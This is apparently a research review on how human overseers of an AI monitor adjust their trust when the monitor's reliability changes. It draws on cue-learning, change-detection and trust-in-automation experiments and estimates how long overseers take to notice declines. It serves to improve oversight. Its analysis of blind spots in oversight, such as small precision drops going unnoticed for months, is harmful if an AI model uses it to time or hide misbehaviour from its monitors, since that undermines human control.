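In the experiment by Dudycha and colleagues, people predicted an outcome from one cue whose validity either fell from .895 to .634 or rose from .634 to .895. The cue accounts for 80% of the variation in the outcome at the higher validity and 40% at the lower. Before the shift, people's judgments followed the cue about as closely as the outcome did. After a fall, people over-relied on the cue, following it much too closely, and after a rise they under-relied on it.

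People may adjust faster when a cue becomes less valid than when it becomes more valid. Brehmer and Lindberg (1972) found this pattern in two experiments with 64 students, in which they lowered or raised a cue's validity by adding or removing random variation in the outcome. The size of the change had no reliable effect.

Research on choices gives similar results. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs changed over time. People found it harder to detect that a risky option had improved than that it had become worse. This difference remained even when people saw the payoffs of options they had not chosen, so it was not only because they had stopped choosing the poor option and missed its improvement. This is supporting evidence at best, because choosing between gambles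 is quite different from judging sessions with a monitor's help.

Other changes are harder to describe as better or worse. In 1969, Summers gave 120 students a task with three cues, then changed which cues mattered, the rule connecting them to the outcome, or both. The type of change affected how far performance initially fell and how fast it recovered. An overseer might face a cue change when a developer improves the summary but neglects the score, and a rule change when a new severity scale changes what a 3 means. A recovery time measured for one kind of change cannot be used for the other.

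Cues can also begin to overlap. Schenck (1969) trained ten groups of ten people on two unrelated cues for 120 trials, then made the cues overlap in most groups for the next 120. People's judgments became more consistent as the overlap grew, mainly in the more predictable tasks. This happened even in groups where the overlap made the outcome less predictable from the two cues together. If a developer rebuilt a monitor so that one model wrote both the score and the summary, overseers' judgments might also become steadier even as the two signals together predicted the outcome less well.

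### Signals that used to be useless

Relearning is harder when a poor monitor improves, because its overseers have had good reason to ignore it. Psychologists have found that people learn more slowly about cues that used to be uninformative, an effect called learned predictiveness. Lochman and Wills (2003) and Le Pelley and McLaren (2003) both reported it. *Transfer of associability and relational structure in human associative learning* (Livesey, Don and colleagues, 2018) explains Le Pelley and McLaren's experiment in detail.

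Participants played an allergist who had to work out which foods were making a patient ill. Each meal contained two foods. The patient might get a fever after cheese with either apple or bread, but a rash after chicken with either apple or bread. Cheese and chicken therefore predicted the symptom perfectly, while apple and bread were no help in telling fever from rash.

The participants then moved on to a second patient with different symptoms. Each of this patient's meals paired a food that had been useful with the first patient with one that had been useless. Both foods now predicted the new symptom equally well, but participants learned more, and faster, about the formerly useful one. In a later test, they linked pairs of formerly useful foods to the new symptoms more strongly than pairs of formerly useless ones.

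The usual explanation is that people learn to attend to cues that have predicted something that matters, and keep attending to them when the outcomes change. Mackintosh's 1975 theory adds that cues compete, so a cue loses attention when a better one is present. Later experiments did not support this part, because the effect also appeared when participants saw each cue on its own during the first stage. A monitor could therefore lose its overseers' attention by being uninformative, even without a better signal beside it.

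Some cues are informative only in combination with others. For example, a low score may reassure an overseer only if the monitor had access to the agent's reasoning. Earlier studies disagreed about whether people later learn about such cues as readily as about cues that were useful on their own. In three experiments, Livesey and colleagues found that later learning benefited more when cues had been useful on their own. They also found that people solved a new problem that required combining cues faster when those cues came from earlier problems of the same kind. So an overseer may bring to an updated monitor both a sense of which signals deserve attention and an expectation about how those signals combine.

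Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 1% of 10,000 sessions are bad, it produces 1,050 alerts, of which 60 (about 6%) are correct. A sensible overseer opens perhaps one alert in ten and relies mainly on the written summaries. An update then raises the hit rate to 90% and cuts the false-alarm rate to 2%. The monitor now produces 288 alerts, of which 90 (31%) are correct.

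If the overseer still opens one alert in ten, they will open about 29, of which nine will be correct. Their past experience would have led them to expect about two, so this is strong evidence that the alerts have improved. But each of those nine sessions also came with a summary, and if the summary looked worrying too, the overseer could credit either signal for finding the bad session. The allergist experiment suggests that they will tend to credit the signal they already trusted. They would then keep opening one alert in ten, and leave about 81 correctly flagged sessions unopened for every 10,000 sessions the monitor checks.

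It is hard to say how strong this tendency would be in practice. In the allergist task, the new symptoms always followed the foods, whereas monitoring signals remain fallible even after they improve. The best evidence against a large effect comes from the comic-figure experiment. One of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested let attention vary from cue to cue, which implies that people adjust faster for features that used to matter. For 23 of the 51 participants, this model predicted judgments after the change less well than a baseline that ignored the features. But the model also tied attention to how conspicuous a feature was, so the result counts more against that model than against learned predictiveness in general.

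The same experiment gives a hint that people can overlook an improvement in one cue when another improves more. Two features gained weight at the change, one rising from 1 to 6 and the other from 2 to 4. People learned about the second more slowly than the researchers' better models predicted. If an update greatly improved a monitor's summaries and slightly improved its scores, overseers might be slow to notice the change in the scores.

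In *The onset of uncertainty facilitates the learning of new associations*, Easdale, Le Pelley and Beesley (2019) found that when reliable cues suddenly became uncertain, people paid more attention to them and learned new associations more easily. This could be one reason why people react faster when a cue gets worse than when it improves. The failures of a previously good monitor are surprising and draw attention, while people who have stopped looking at a poor monitor won't notice that it has improved.

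### From trials to days

The table brings together the experiments that bear most directly on speed.

| Study | What changed | How people adjusted | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues (nurses) | Best and worst of three cues swapped weights | Right order after 41–60 trials, compared with 20 or fewer at first | True number after every trial |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Two best of four cues became useless, and the other two gained weight | Average error fell from 10.6 to 7.4 over 200 trials; some people did not improve | Correct answer and points after every trial |
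| *Learning in a changing environment* | Abrupt and gradual changes in several cues | People responded to both | Outcome feedback |
| Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha | One cue's validity fell from .895 to .634, or rose by as much | Too much reliance after the fall, too little after the rise | Outcome feedback |
| Brehmer and Lindberg (1972) | Random variation in the outcome rose or fell | Faster response to a rise | Outcome feedback |
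| Le Pelley and McLaren | Formerly useless cues became informative | Slower learning than for formerly useful cues | Symptom for every meal |

Only the nurses' experiment reports how many trials people needed to reach a definite standard, and that standard was low: getting three cues in the right order. The other results are better read as showing which shifts take longer to relearn. Still, the figure of 41 to 60 trials helps in estimating what laboratory speeds might mean at work.

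A trial in these experiments is a judgment followed by the truth. For an overseer, a judged session counts as a trial in this sense only if someone later establishes what the agent did and tells the overseer. The time needed to adjust is therefore roughly:

working days = outcomes needed / (sessions judged per day × share of those sessions whose truth the overseer learns)

An overseer who judges 20 flagged sessions a day and learns the truth about one in ten receives two outcomes a day. At the nurses' pace, they would need four to six working weeks to put three signals back in the right order. If they learned the truth about only one in a hundred, they would need most of a year or more, and the developer might well have changed the monitor again by then. They would judge the same number of sessions each month in either case, so experience on the job is a poor guide to how far someone has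 adjusted.

Outcomes also differ in how much they reveal. The nurses learned a number each time and could see how far off they had been, while an overseer often learns only whether a session was bad. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (Foucault and Meyniel, 2024) points out that when people are learning a probability, they cannot tell from a single observation whether the probability has changed or the result was due to chance. For example, if two-thirds of alerts were already false, one more false alert is very little evidence that the monitor's reliability has changed.

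Small shifts can therefore take a long time to detect even with perfect reasoning. In the earlier example of an agent that is harder to read, the precision of the monitor's alerts fell from 31% to 23%. Someone who knew the old figure exactly and applied a standard statistical test would need to learn whether each of roughly 190 alerts was correct to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At two outcomes a day, that would take about 95 working days. A fall from 31% to 4% could be detected within a few weeks at most.

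Delayed feedback adds to all of these figures. If investigations take two weeks, every verdict the overseer receives in the first two weeks after an update is about a session the old monitor checked. An overseer who does not track the dates will become more confident during that time in cue weights that are already out of date.

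## What determines how quickly beliefs about a signal should change, and do change?

When feedback is scarce, an overseer has to learn as much as possible from each investigated alert without reading too much into it. Someone who revises their opinion sharply after every false alert will soon notice if a monitor gets worse, but will also repeatedly lose trust in a monitor that is as reliable as before. O'Reilly (2013), in *Making predictions in a changing world*, treats this as a question of how far back to look. Older observations make an estimate more accurate while conditions are stable, but mislead after conditions change.

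### A fixed learning rate

The delta rule is a simple and widely used model of how people update an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

The error is the outcome minus the old estimate. When an overseer is estimating a monitor's precision, the outcome for each checked alert (one whose truth the overseer has learned) is 1 if the alert was correct and 0 if it was false. The imaginary learner in the discussion of the nurses, who moved each cue weight 2% of the way towards its best value, followed a version of this rule with a learning rate of 0.02.

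With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimated precision of 0.80, a false alert lowers the estimate to 0.72 and a correct one raises it to 0.82. If the true precision is 0.80, correct alerts are four times as common as false ones, so the small rises and larger falls cancel out on average.

Now suppose the precision drops to 0.3. Each checked alert closes, on average, a tenth of the remaining gap, so the average estimate after *n* checked alerts is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. Closing half of the original gap takes about 7 checked alerts, and closing 90% takes about 22.

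A higher learning rate shortens this delay but makes the estimate less steady:

| Learning rate | Checked alerts to cover half the drop | Checked alerts to cover 90% | Estimate after one false alert, starting from 0.80 | Typical swing while nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 | 76 | 0.78 | ±0.05 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 0.72 | ±0.09 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 0.56 | ±0.17 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate when the true precision stays at 0.8. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *a*/(2 − *a*)), where *p* is the precision and *a* is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.3, a single false alert makes a good monitor look mediocre, and a few correct alerts in a row make it look nearly perfect.

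*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) illustrates the same trade-off with an imaginary share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A trader with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts the price well before the jump but undervalues the share for several days afterwards. A trader with a higher rate catches up quickly but makes larger errors when the price is stable. The best learning rate is low before the jump and high just after it, so neither trader can do well throughout.

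### Working out whether something has changed

An overseer could instead keep an estimate based on long experience and abandon it only when there is good evidence of a change. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh that evidence. The overseer starts with the prior odds that the monitor has changed and, after checking each alert, multiplies the current odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result of the check is if the monitor has changed than if it hasn't.

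Suppose an overseer puts the odds at 1 to 99 that an update has cut a monitor's precision from 0.8 to 0.3. A false alert is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely if the precision has dropped, so it multiplies the odds of a drop by 3.5. A correct alert is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely, so it lowers the odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* uses this form, defining a belief as the logarithm of the odds and adding a log-likelihood ratio for each observation.

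If the precision really has dropped to 0.3, 70% of alerts are false and 30% are correct. The average log-likelihood ratio per checked alert is therefore:

0.7 × ln 3.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.375 = 0.877 − 0.294 = 0.58

Raising odds of 1 to 99 to even odds requires evidence totaling ln 99, or about 4.6. Each checked alert adds 0.58 on average, so this takes about 8 checked alerts.

A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 is far harder to detect. A false alert is then only 1.5 times as likely after the drop as before it, and a correct alert is 0.875 times as likely:

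0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 = 0.122 − 0.093 = 0.028

Reaching even odds now takes about 160 checked alerts. This drop is a fifth the size of the large one but takes about twenty times as long to detect, because the evidence in each alert is roughly proportional to the square of the drop. An overseer who checks two alerts a day would reach even odds in four working days after the large drop and in about sixteen weeks after the small one. With the delta rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would soon drift towards 0.7, but chance moves it by about as much when nothing has changed, so this method would not avoid the problem.

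These are averages, and how quickly beliefs should change after the large drop depends heavily on luck. Four false alerts in a row raise the odds of a drop from 1:99 to better than even. The first four alerts after the drop would all be false 24% of the time. If the precision were still 0.8, any given four alerts would all be false only about once in 600 times.

The prior odds matter less than one might expect. O'Reilly points out that someone who expects a change every 10,000 observations should demand more evidence than someone who expects one every ten. But each checked alert multiplies the odds, so an overseer who starts at 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 99 needs only twice as many, about 16, to reach even odds of the large drop.

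Real overseers would usually need more alerts than calculated here, because these calculations are for an overseer who knows the old precision, knows what the new one would be, and counts only alerts from after the possible change. An overseer who does not know when a change might have happened has to allow for one before every alert. The rule in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* does this by adjusting the old belief for the chance of a switch before adding each new piece of evidence.

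### Noise, ignorance and real change

A false alert can surprise an overseer for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Risk** is the uncertainty that remains even when a person knows the probabilities. A monitor with a precision of 0.8 is wrong one time in five, and an overseer who knows this should not change their mind after one false alert.
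- **Estimation uncertainty** is a person's ignorance of the probabilities. Overseers have a lot of it when they start using a new monitor, and should learn quickly from each outcome.
- **Unexpected uncertainty** is the chance that the probabilities have suddenly changed, for example because a developer has updated the monitor. The more likely this is, the more of their old experience an overseer should discard.

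Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts combine these in a formula for the learning rate:

new learning rate = 1 / (1 + λ / old learning rate)

Here λ is the person's estimate of the probability that nothing has just changed. If λ stays at 1, the learning rate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the person is averaging everything they have seen. When a surprising run of outcomes makes λ fall towards zero, the learning rate rises towards 1 and the person starts again. If λ is always 0.9, the learning rate settles at 0.1. In this model, an overseer who always uses a learning rate of 0.1 is acting as if the monitor had a one-in-ten chance of having just changed at every checked alert.

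People do seem to raise their learning rates after surprises. In 2010, Nassar and colleagues studied this with a task in which people predicted the next number in a series whose average occasionally jumped. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* sets out a model that captures key aspects of how people perform on this task:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, given the latest number, and τ reflects how uncertain the person already was. Suppose the numbers range from 0 to 300 and usually fall within about 25 of their average, and the average has a 10% chance of jumping each time. Someone who predicts 150 and sees 170 should put the chance of a jump at about 3%. If τ is 0.1, their learning rate should be about 0.13. If they see 250 instead, the chance of a jump is about 99%, and they should move their prediction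 almost all the way to the new number.

A single correct or false alert cannot be this surprising. Foucault and Meyniel tested how much this matters by giving 96 people two tasks. In one, they tracked the position of a hidden person throwing snowballs from where the snowballs landed. In the other, they tracked the share of blue on a hidden blue and yellow wheel, seeing only one colour per spin. A new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds, and people moved a slider to their current estimate, so the researchers could calculate a learning rate for each observation without fitting a model.

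When the snowball thrower moved, people's learning rate jumped at once to nearly 1 and soon fell again. When the wheel changed, their learning rate rose more gradually and was still above its earlier level eight observations later. Both patterns closely matched those of an ideal learner. People's estimates correlated .96 with the ideal learner's for positions and .80 for probabilities.

If investigators rated harm on the monitor's own severity scale, instead of only judging each alert correct or false, an overseer's task would be more like the snowball task. Learning that the monitor gave a 1 to a session that investigators rated 4 would be like seeing a snowball land on the far side of the field. That single error could be enough to raise serious doubt about the monitor.

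People may match an ideal learner without doing its calculations, which take a lot of memory because they keep track of every moment when a change might have occurred. Wilson and colleagues showed that a small number of delta rules, each with its own fixed learning rate, can do nearly as well if the learner shifts weight among them as the evidence for a change rises and falls. This mixture matched people's predictions better than the full Bayesian calculation or a single delta rule.

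Foucault and Meyniel's participants also knew that someone might replace the wheel at any time. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts examined what happens without this knowledge. Their participants chose repeatedly among six locations on a board, where each choice could win money, lose money or do neither. The probabilities of these outcomes sometimes jumped, more often at the red locations than at the blue ones. People who knew how the game worked, but not the probabilities or when they would jump, chose much as a Bayesian learner would. When the researchers did not mention the jumps, a Bayesian model explained people's choices no better than simple reinforcement learning, and questionnaires afterwards showed that they had not realised the probabilities jumped.

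An overseer who assumes that a monitor's reliability is fixed may likewise put a run of false alerts down to bad luck.

People can also learn, over a longer period, how fast to learn in a particular setting. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* describes two experiments, with 50 and 53 people, in which participants played a crab-fishing game. A boat took each person to one of six places around an island, where they dropped a cage several times and saw where the crabs appeared. At some places the crabs kept appearing near the same spot, so a person could learn almost everything from the first drop, but at others the crabs were scattered and a person could learn little from it.

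Within each visit, people's learning rates fell as they learned where the crabs were. But people also came to react more strongly to the first drop at places where it was informative. The size of the first error didn't indicate which kind of place they were in, so they must have relied on earlier visits.

An overseer who has seen a monitor through many updates might similarly learn how much the first few checked alerts after an update reveal, but this would probably take a long time. In the first experiment, people visited each kind of place 20 times, and the difference between the most and least informative places was detectable only in the second half. If a developer updated a monitor once a month, ten updates would take most of a year.

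### When people overreact and when they underreact

The right response to a surprising observation depends on how precise the signals are and how often the underlying conditions change. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) found that people focus on the signals and give too little weight to these two features of the system that produces them, a tendency they call system neglect.

In their experiments, a computer drew red and blue balls from a bin that contained mostly red ones. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin that contained mostly blue ones. Participants always knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, so they had enough information to calculate the probability that the switch had already happened.

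The same draws can justify very different beliefs in different systems. Suppose the first two balls are both blue. If the red bin is 60% red, the blue bin is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%, the probability that the computer has switched is 17%. If the bins are 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 10%, the probability is 92%. Someone who answered 60% in both cases would overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

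The third experiment, in which 50 people guessed the colour of the next ball, shows this most clearly. They should have started guessing blue as soon as the computer was more likely than not to have switched. In the noisiest and most stable system, they first guessed blue when the chance of a switch was, on average, only 11%, but in the most precise and least stable system they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their guesses 42% more often than an ideal guesser would have.

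People's overall level of reaction differed when they estimated probabilities instead of guessing colours. In the first experiment, 40 people underreacted in 11 of 12 systems, but they still underreacted most in the system with the most precise signals and the most frequent changes. The theory predicts only this relative pattern, so we cannot use it to predict whether a particular overseer will react too much or too little overall.

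Random mistakes could also produce this pattern, because if the right answer is close to 100%, any error has to be an underestimate. Massey and Wu addressed this in their second experiment by choosing sequences for which the right answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%, whatever the system. The 32 participants still overreacted in noisy, stable systems and underreacted in precise, unstable ones.

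We can estimate where an overseer would fall on this scale. An alert is 1.5 times as likely to be false at a precision of 0.7 as at 0.8. In Massey and Wu's noisiest systems, a blue ball was also 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before it. If a developer changes the monitor about once a month and the overseer learns the truth about two alerts a day, there is roughly one change for every 40 checked alerts, or a 2.5% chance of a change per alert. The most stable systems in the third experiment changed at the same rate. An overseer watching for modest declines is therefore in the situation where people were quickest to see changes that had not happened.

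Overseers are more likely to underreact when changes are frequent and have large effects. If a monitor's precision falls from 0.95 to 0.5, each alert is ten times as likely to be false. If the monitor is updated weekly and overseers check two alerts each working day, there is one update for every ten checked alerts. Overseers of a monitor under rapid development might therefore dismiss the first false alerts after a bad update, even though those alerts are strong evidence that the monitor has become less reliable.

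The comparison is imperfect because Massey and Wu's participants knew how the system worked, while overseers have to guess how often a monitor changes and by how much. But if people neglect this information when it is on the screen, they are unlikely to make good use of a vague impression of it.

Practice helps only partly. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) assigned each of 240 people to one of twelve systems and gave them 20 series of ten draws from it. After each series, participants learned whether and when a switch had occurred. Between the first four series and the last four, their earnings rose from 84% to 87% of what an ideal learner would have made. System neglect was strongest at the start but still clear at the end.

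Most of the improvement came in systems with precise signals. When the chance of a switch was 5%, people started out about equally accurate at every level of precision. They improved with the most precise signals but not with moderately precise or noisy ones.

A possible reason is that noisy systems keep contradicting what people have just concluded. For example, someone sees a blue ball and suspects a switch, but the next ball is red. Li and colleagues measured how often this happened in each system, and the measure accounted for 40% of the differences in learning. The evidence that these contradictions are the cause is fairly weak, because there were only twelve systems and no experiment varied the contradictions on their own.

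If the explanation is right, overseers will find it hard to learn from experience to recognise small declines. After a drop in precision from 0.8 to 0.7, 70% of false alerts are followed by a correct one, which makes it seem that nothing is wrong, compared with only 30% after a drop to 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest that organisations could have people wait before they react to signs of change. For example, a security team might agree to check a set number of a monitor's alerts before changing how it treats them. This would reduce overreaction to noise but also delay the response to a serious failure.

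### Gradual adjustment or sudden jumps?

In the delta rule, an estimate moves a little after every outcome. Some psychologists think that people instead keep a belief until the evidence against it becomes too strong, and then replace it. If learning is gradual, an overseer's opinion of a failing monitor should already be falling before they notice a problem, but if people replace beliefs all at once, it may not change at all until it drops suddenly.

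In 2014, Gallistel and colleagues argued that people change their estimates in jumps. They had people watch a computer draw rings from a box, one at a time, and use a slider to estimate the share that were green. People left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it, sometimes by a lot, but they still tracked the true share quite accurately. The researchers concluded that models in which people update after every draw could not explain this pattern. In the model they proposed, which follows the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", a person checks whether the current estimate still fits the evidence. If it doesn't, the person decides whether the box has changed, and may later reverse that decision.

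Forsgren and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2023. They compared models on other researchers' published data and found that gradual learning combined with a threshold for responding explained the data better. In this account, a person's private estimate changes after every draw, but they move the slider only when it is far enough from what they now believe. People's reports could therefore jump even if their beliefs change smoothly.

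In their next study, Forsgren and colleagues questioned whether the jumps were as common as they had seemed. The four earlier studies of this kind had tested only 39 people in total, and in three of them the true share had itself changed in jumps. The researchers had 60 people estimate the share of blue rings over 2,000 draws while the true share rose and fell smoothly. They warned half of the participants that the contents of the box might change. In both the warned and unwarned groups, half of the people dragged the slider with the mouse, while for the others the slider followed the mouse automatically.

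| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging the slider | 40 draws between changes; average error 0.31 | 10 draws between changes; average error 0.16 |
| Slider follows the mouse | 8 draws between changes; average error 0.28 | 5 draws between changes; average error 0.26 |

Only people who received the warning and had to drag the slider reproduced the earlier combination of accurate estimates and occasional jumps. The effort of dragging explains much of the waiting, which supports the idea of a response threshold. But the warning also reduced the average error from 0.30 to 0.21 across the two slider conditions. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that a full theory of what people do needs both gradual learning and hypothesis testing.

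The most relevant evidence for monitoring comes from *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* by Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024). They fitted eight models to data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and used a slider to estimate the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning in most versions of the task. The slider's default position was 50%, so repeating an estimate probably took about as much effort as changing it.

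A delta rule with two speeds fitted best overall. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. When the two differ by more than a threshold, the person reports the fast one instead. In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.38 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 0.35.

Suppose a person with these average values is judging a monitor's alerts, and both estimates start at 0.80. One false alert lowers the slow estimate to 0.78 and the fast one to 0.50. The gap is still within the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 0.78. A second false alert lowers the estimates to 0.75 and 0.31. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 0.31. If the next alert is correct, the gap falls back within the threshold and the person reports 0.76. Two false alerts in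 a row would therefore sharply lower the person's reported confidence, and a single correct alert could reverse most of the drop. If the monitor's reliability really did decline, the slow estimate would take about 23 checked alerts to move halfway to the new level.

The averages combine results from people who differed greatly. Strickland and colleagues found one clearly best model for 83% of the students. Depending on the version of the task, one of the two delta-rule models was best for 26% to 61% of these students, Gallistel's model for 9% to 37%, and a model with no learning for 7% to 47%. That last group was largest when the aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70% and later recovered.

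This makes an overseer's visible behaviour hard for an organisation to interpret. Opening every alert is a habit, and changing it takes effort, as dragging the slider does. An overseer who has treated a monitor's alerts the same way for months may have noticed nothing, or may have been losing confidence but not yet enough to act on it.

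## What happens to trust when an automated aid gets better or worse?

Experiments on trust in automation are closer to an overseer's work than most cue-learning tasks are, because participants decide whether to follow a program's advice. Researchers can make the program better or worse partway through and record both how much participants say they trust it and how often they follow it, and the two measures often don't match.

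### Starting with a poor aid

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people judge whether pictures made of small squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49 and each picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its answer first. Participants judged 300 pictures in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every ten pictures. The instructions presented the task as a soil survey in which the aid's accuracy might vary from site to site.

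For 45 people, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. At 50%, the aid was no better than a coin flip, because there were only two possible answers. Their trust started high and fell with some delay. For another 53 people, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but their trust fell too. It did not rise even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes.

In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time and became perfect in the fourth block. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that an aid can start out so poor that people never come to trust it, and that organisations should introduce automation only once it is reasonably reliable.

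Trust during the first block weakens this explanation. People whose aid was right half the time trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that was right 70% of the time, so they had not dismissed it at once. Their trust then kept falling while the aid improved. No group used an aid of constant reliability, so we can't tell how much trust would have drifted over 300 repetitive trials anyway.

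Participants also never learned the right answers, so they could judge the aid only against what they thought they had seen. Someone who judged 70% of the pictures correctly would disagree with a perfect aid on the other 30%, and might think the aid was wrong. Trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own judgment, perhaps because they felt better able to assess the aid.

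A follow-up from the same laboratory did not find the decline again. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who did the same task with an aid that either improved from 50% to 100% reliability or declined from 100% to 50%. This time participants gave their own answer before they saw the aid's, and could then change it. Trust stayed roughly level in both groups. Answering first may have changed how people saw the advice, but the result makes it risky to conclude from one experiment that a bad start ruins trust permanently. In both experiments, though, trust did not rise as a worthless aid became perfect.

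### Losing trust and regaining it

People can regain trust in an aid they have already seen work well. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, giving participants perfect support, then imperfect support, then perfect support again. Participants' trust ratings, behaviour and estimates of the support's reliability all went up, down and up again.

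Rieger and colleagues told each participant that the advice came from either an AI, a human expert or a novice. Participants trusted the AI less than the expert and more than the novice, but they forgave all three to a similar degree after failures. This contradicts the theory that people forgive machines less easily than other people because they expect machines to be flawless.

These participants were in much the same position as an overseer whose monitor has broken and been repaired. If the monitor was poor from the beginning, the overseer is more like the people who started with the coin-flipping aid, and probably needs more persuading to trust it when it improves.

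Researchers often say that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. The most detailed evidence comes from *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), which tracked trust after each success and failure. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial, they made an initial choice, received a recommendation from an aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid's accuracy was fixed at 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the group.

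| Person's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that when the person's own choices were the same, a failure of the aid changed trust about three times as much as a success. Earlier experiments had also found that failures affect trust more than successes do.

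But an unbiased learner would show a similar pattern. Under the delta rule, someone whose trust is at 80 has 80 points to lose and only 20 to gain, so a failure lowers their trust four times as much as a success raises it. In this experiment, trust averaged about 71 at the end. If it was near that level throughout, there was little asymmetry in proportional terms, because the matched failures removed 5% to 6% of the trust people had and the matched successes added 4% to 6% of the trust they lacked.

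One result does not fit this explanation well. People with the 90% aid ended with trust of about 82, compared with 57 for people with the 70% aid, so each success should have raised their trust much less than it did in the 70% group. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes, but with about 25 people in each group, they could have missed an effect.

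The same arithmetic applies to the older experiments that Yang and colleagues cite. In 1992 Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 50 trials, and a pump failed on the 26th and the 40th. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure. In 2012 Manzey and colleagues found a similar result with one or two failures among 20 successes. After 25 successes in a row, people learn far more from a first failure than from another success.

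Better evidence for a real asymmetry would come from comparing improvements and declines of equal size. A bridge-design experiment at Carnegie Mellon University came close to this. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that designers' confidence in an AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. This fits the cue-learning experiments in which people responded faster when a cue became less valid, and the gambling experiments in which they were slow to notice that an option had improved. The recovery in the X-ray task shows that the asymmetry has limits. People probably notice decline sooner than improvement, but the large drop in trust after a single failure is weak evidence for that difference.

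If a failure lowers trust about three times as much as a success raises it, as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest, trust in a monitor rises only when its alerts are right more than about three-quarters of the time. Few monitors of rare misbehaviour are likely to reach that precision. An update that raised a monitor's precision from 6% to 31% would make each alert about five times as likely to be correct, but false alerts would still outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. An overseer who reacted to each alert as Yang and colleagues' participants reacted to each recommendation would therefore keep losing trust in the monitor even after it improved.

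Overseers might not react this way. In a two-choice task, an aid that is right 31% of the time is less accurate than guessing, but an alert with 31% precision is very informative if only 1% of sessions are bad. An overseer who knows the base rate might judge alerts by a different standard, which the participants had no reason to learn.

Yang and colleagues also found that people's trust depended on what happened to them as well as on whether the aid was right. Trust fell more when a person followed bad advice and ended up wrong (−5.0) than when they ignored it and stayed right (−3.7). It rose more when good advice corrected a mistake (+1.9) than when it confirmed what the person already thought (+1.2). Similarly, a false alert that leads an overseer to halt a colleague's work may lower trust more than one they dismiss in a minute, although both are equal evidence about the monitor's reliability.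 A miss that causes no harm may also lower trust less than it should.

### When good advice turns bad

The largest change in this research comes from a chess experiment by Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reported in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles with an AI's help. In each puzzle, players chose a move on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, made their final move, and learned whether it was advantageous. Finally, they rated how good they and the AI were at making moves. Each advantageous move earned five points, each disadvantageous move lost five, and anyone who finished with more than 40 points won extra money.

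The AI's good suggestions were the best move on the board, and its bad ones were the seventh best, which in these puzzles always put the player at a disadvantage. For half of the players, 80% of the AI's suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other half had the poor AI first, and nobody told either group about the change.

Liu (2026) reanalysed these data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Among players whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. This fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. The moves players chose before seeing advice showed no comparable change, so the puzzles had not simply become harder.

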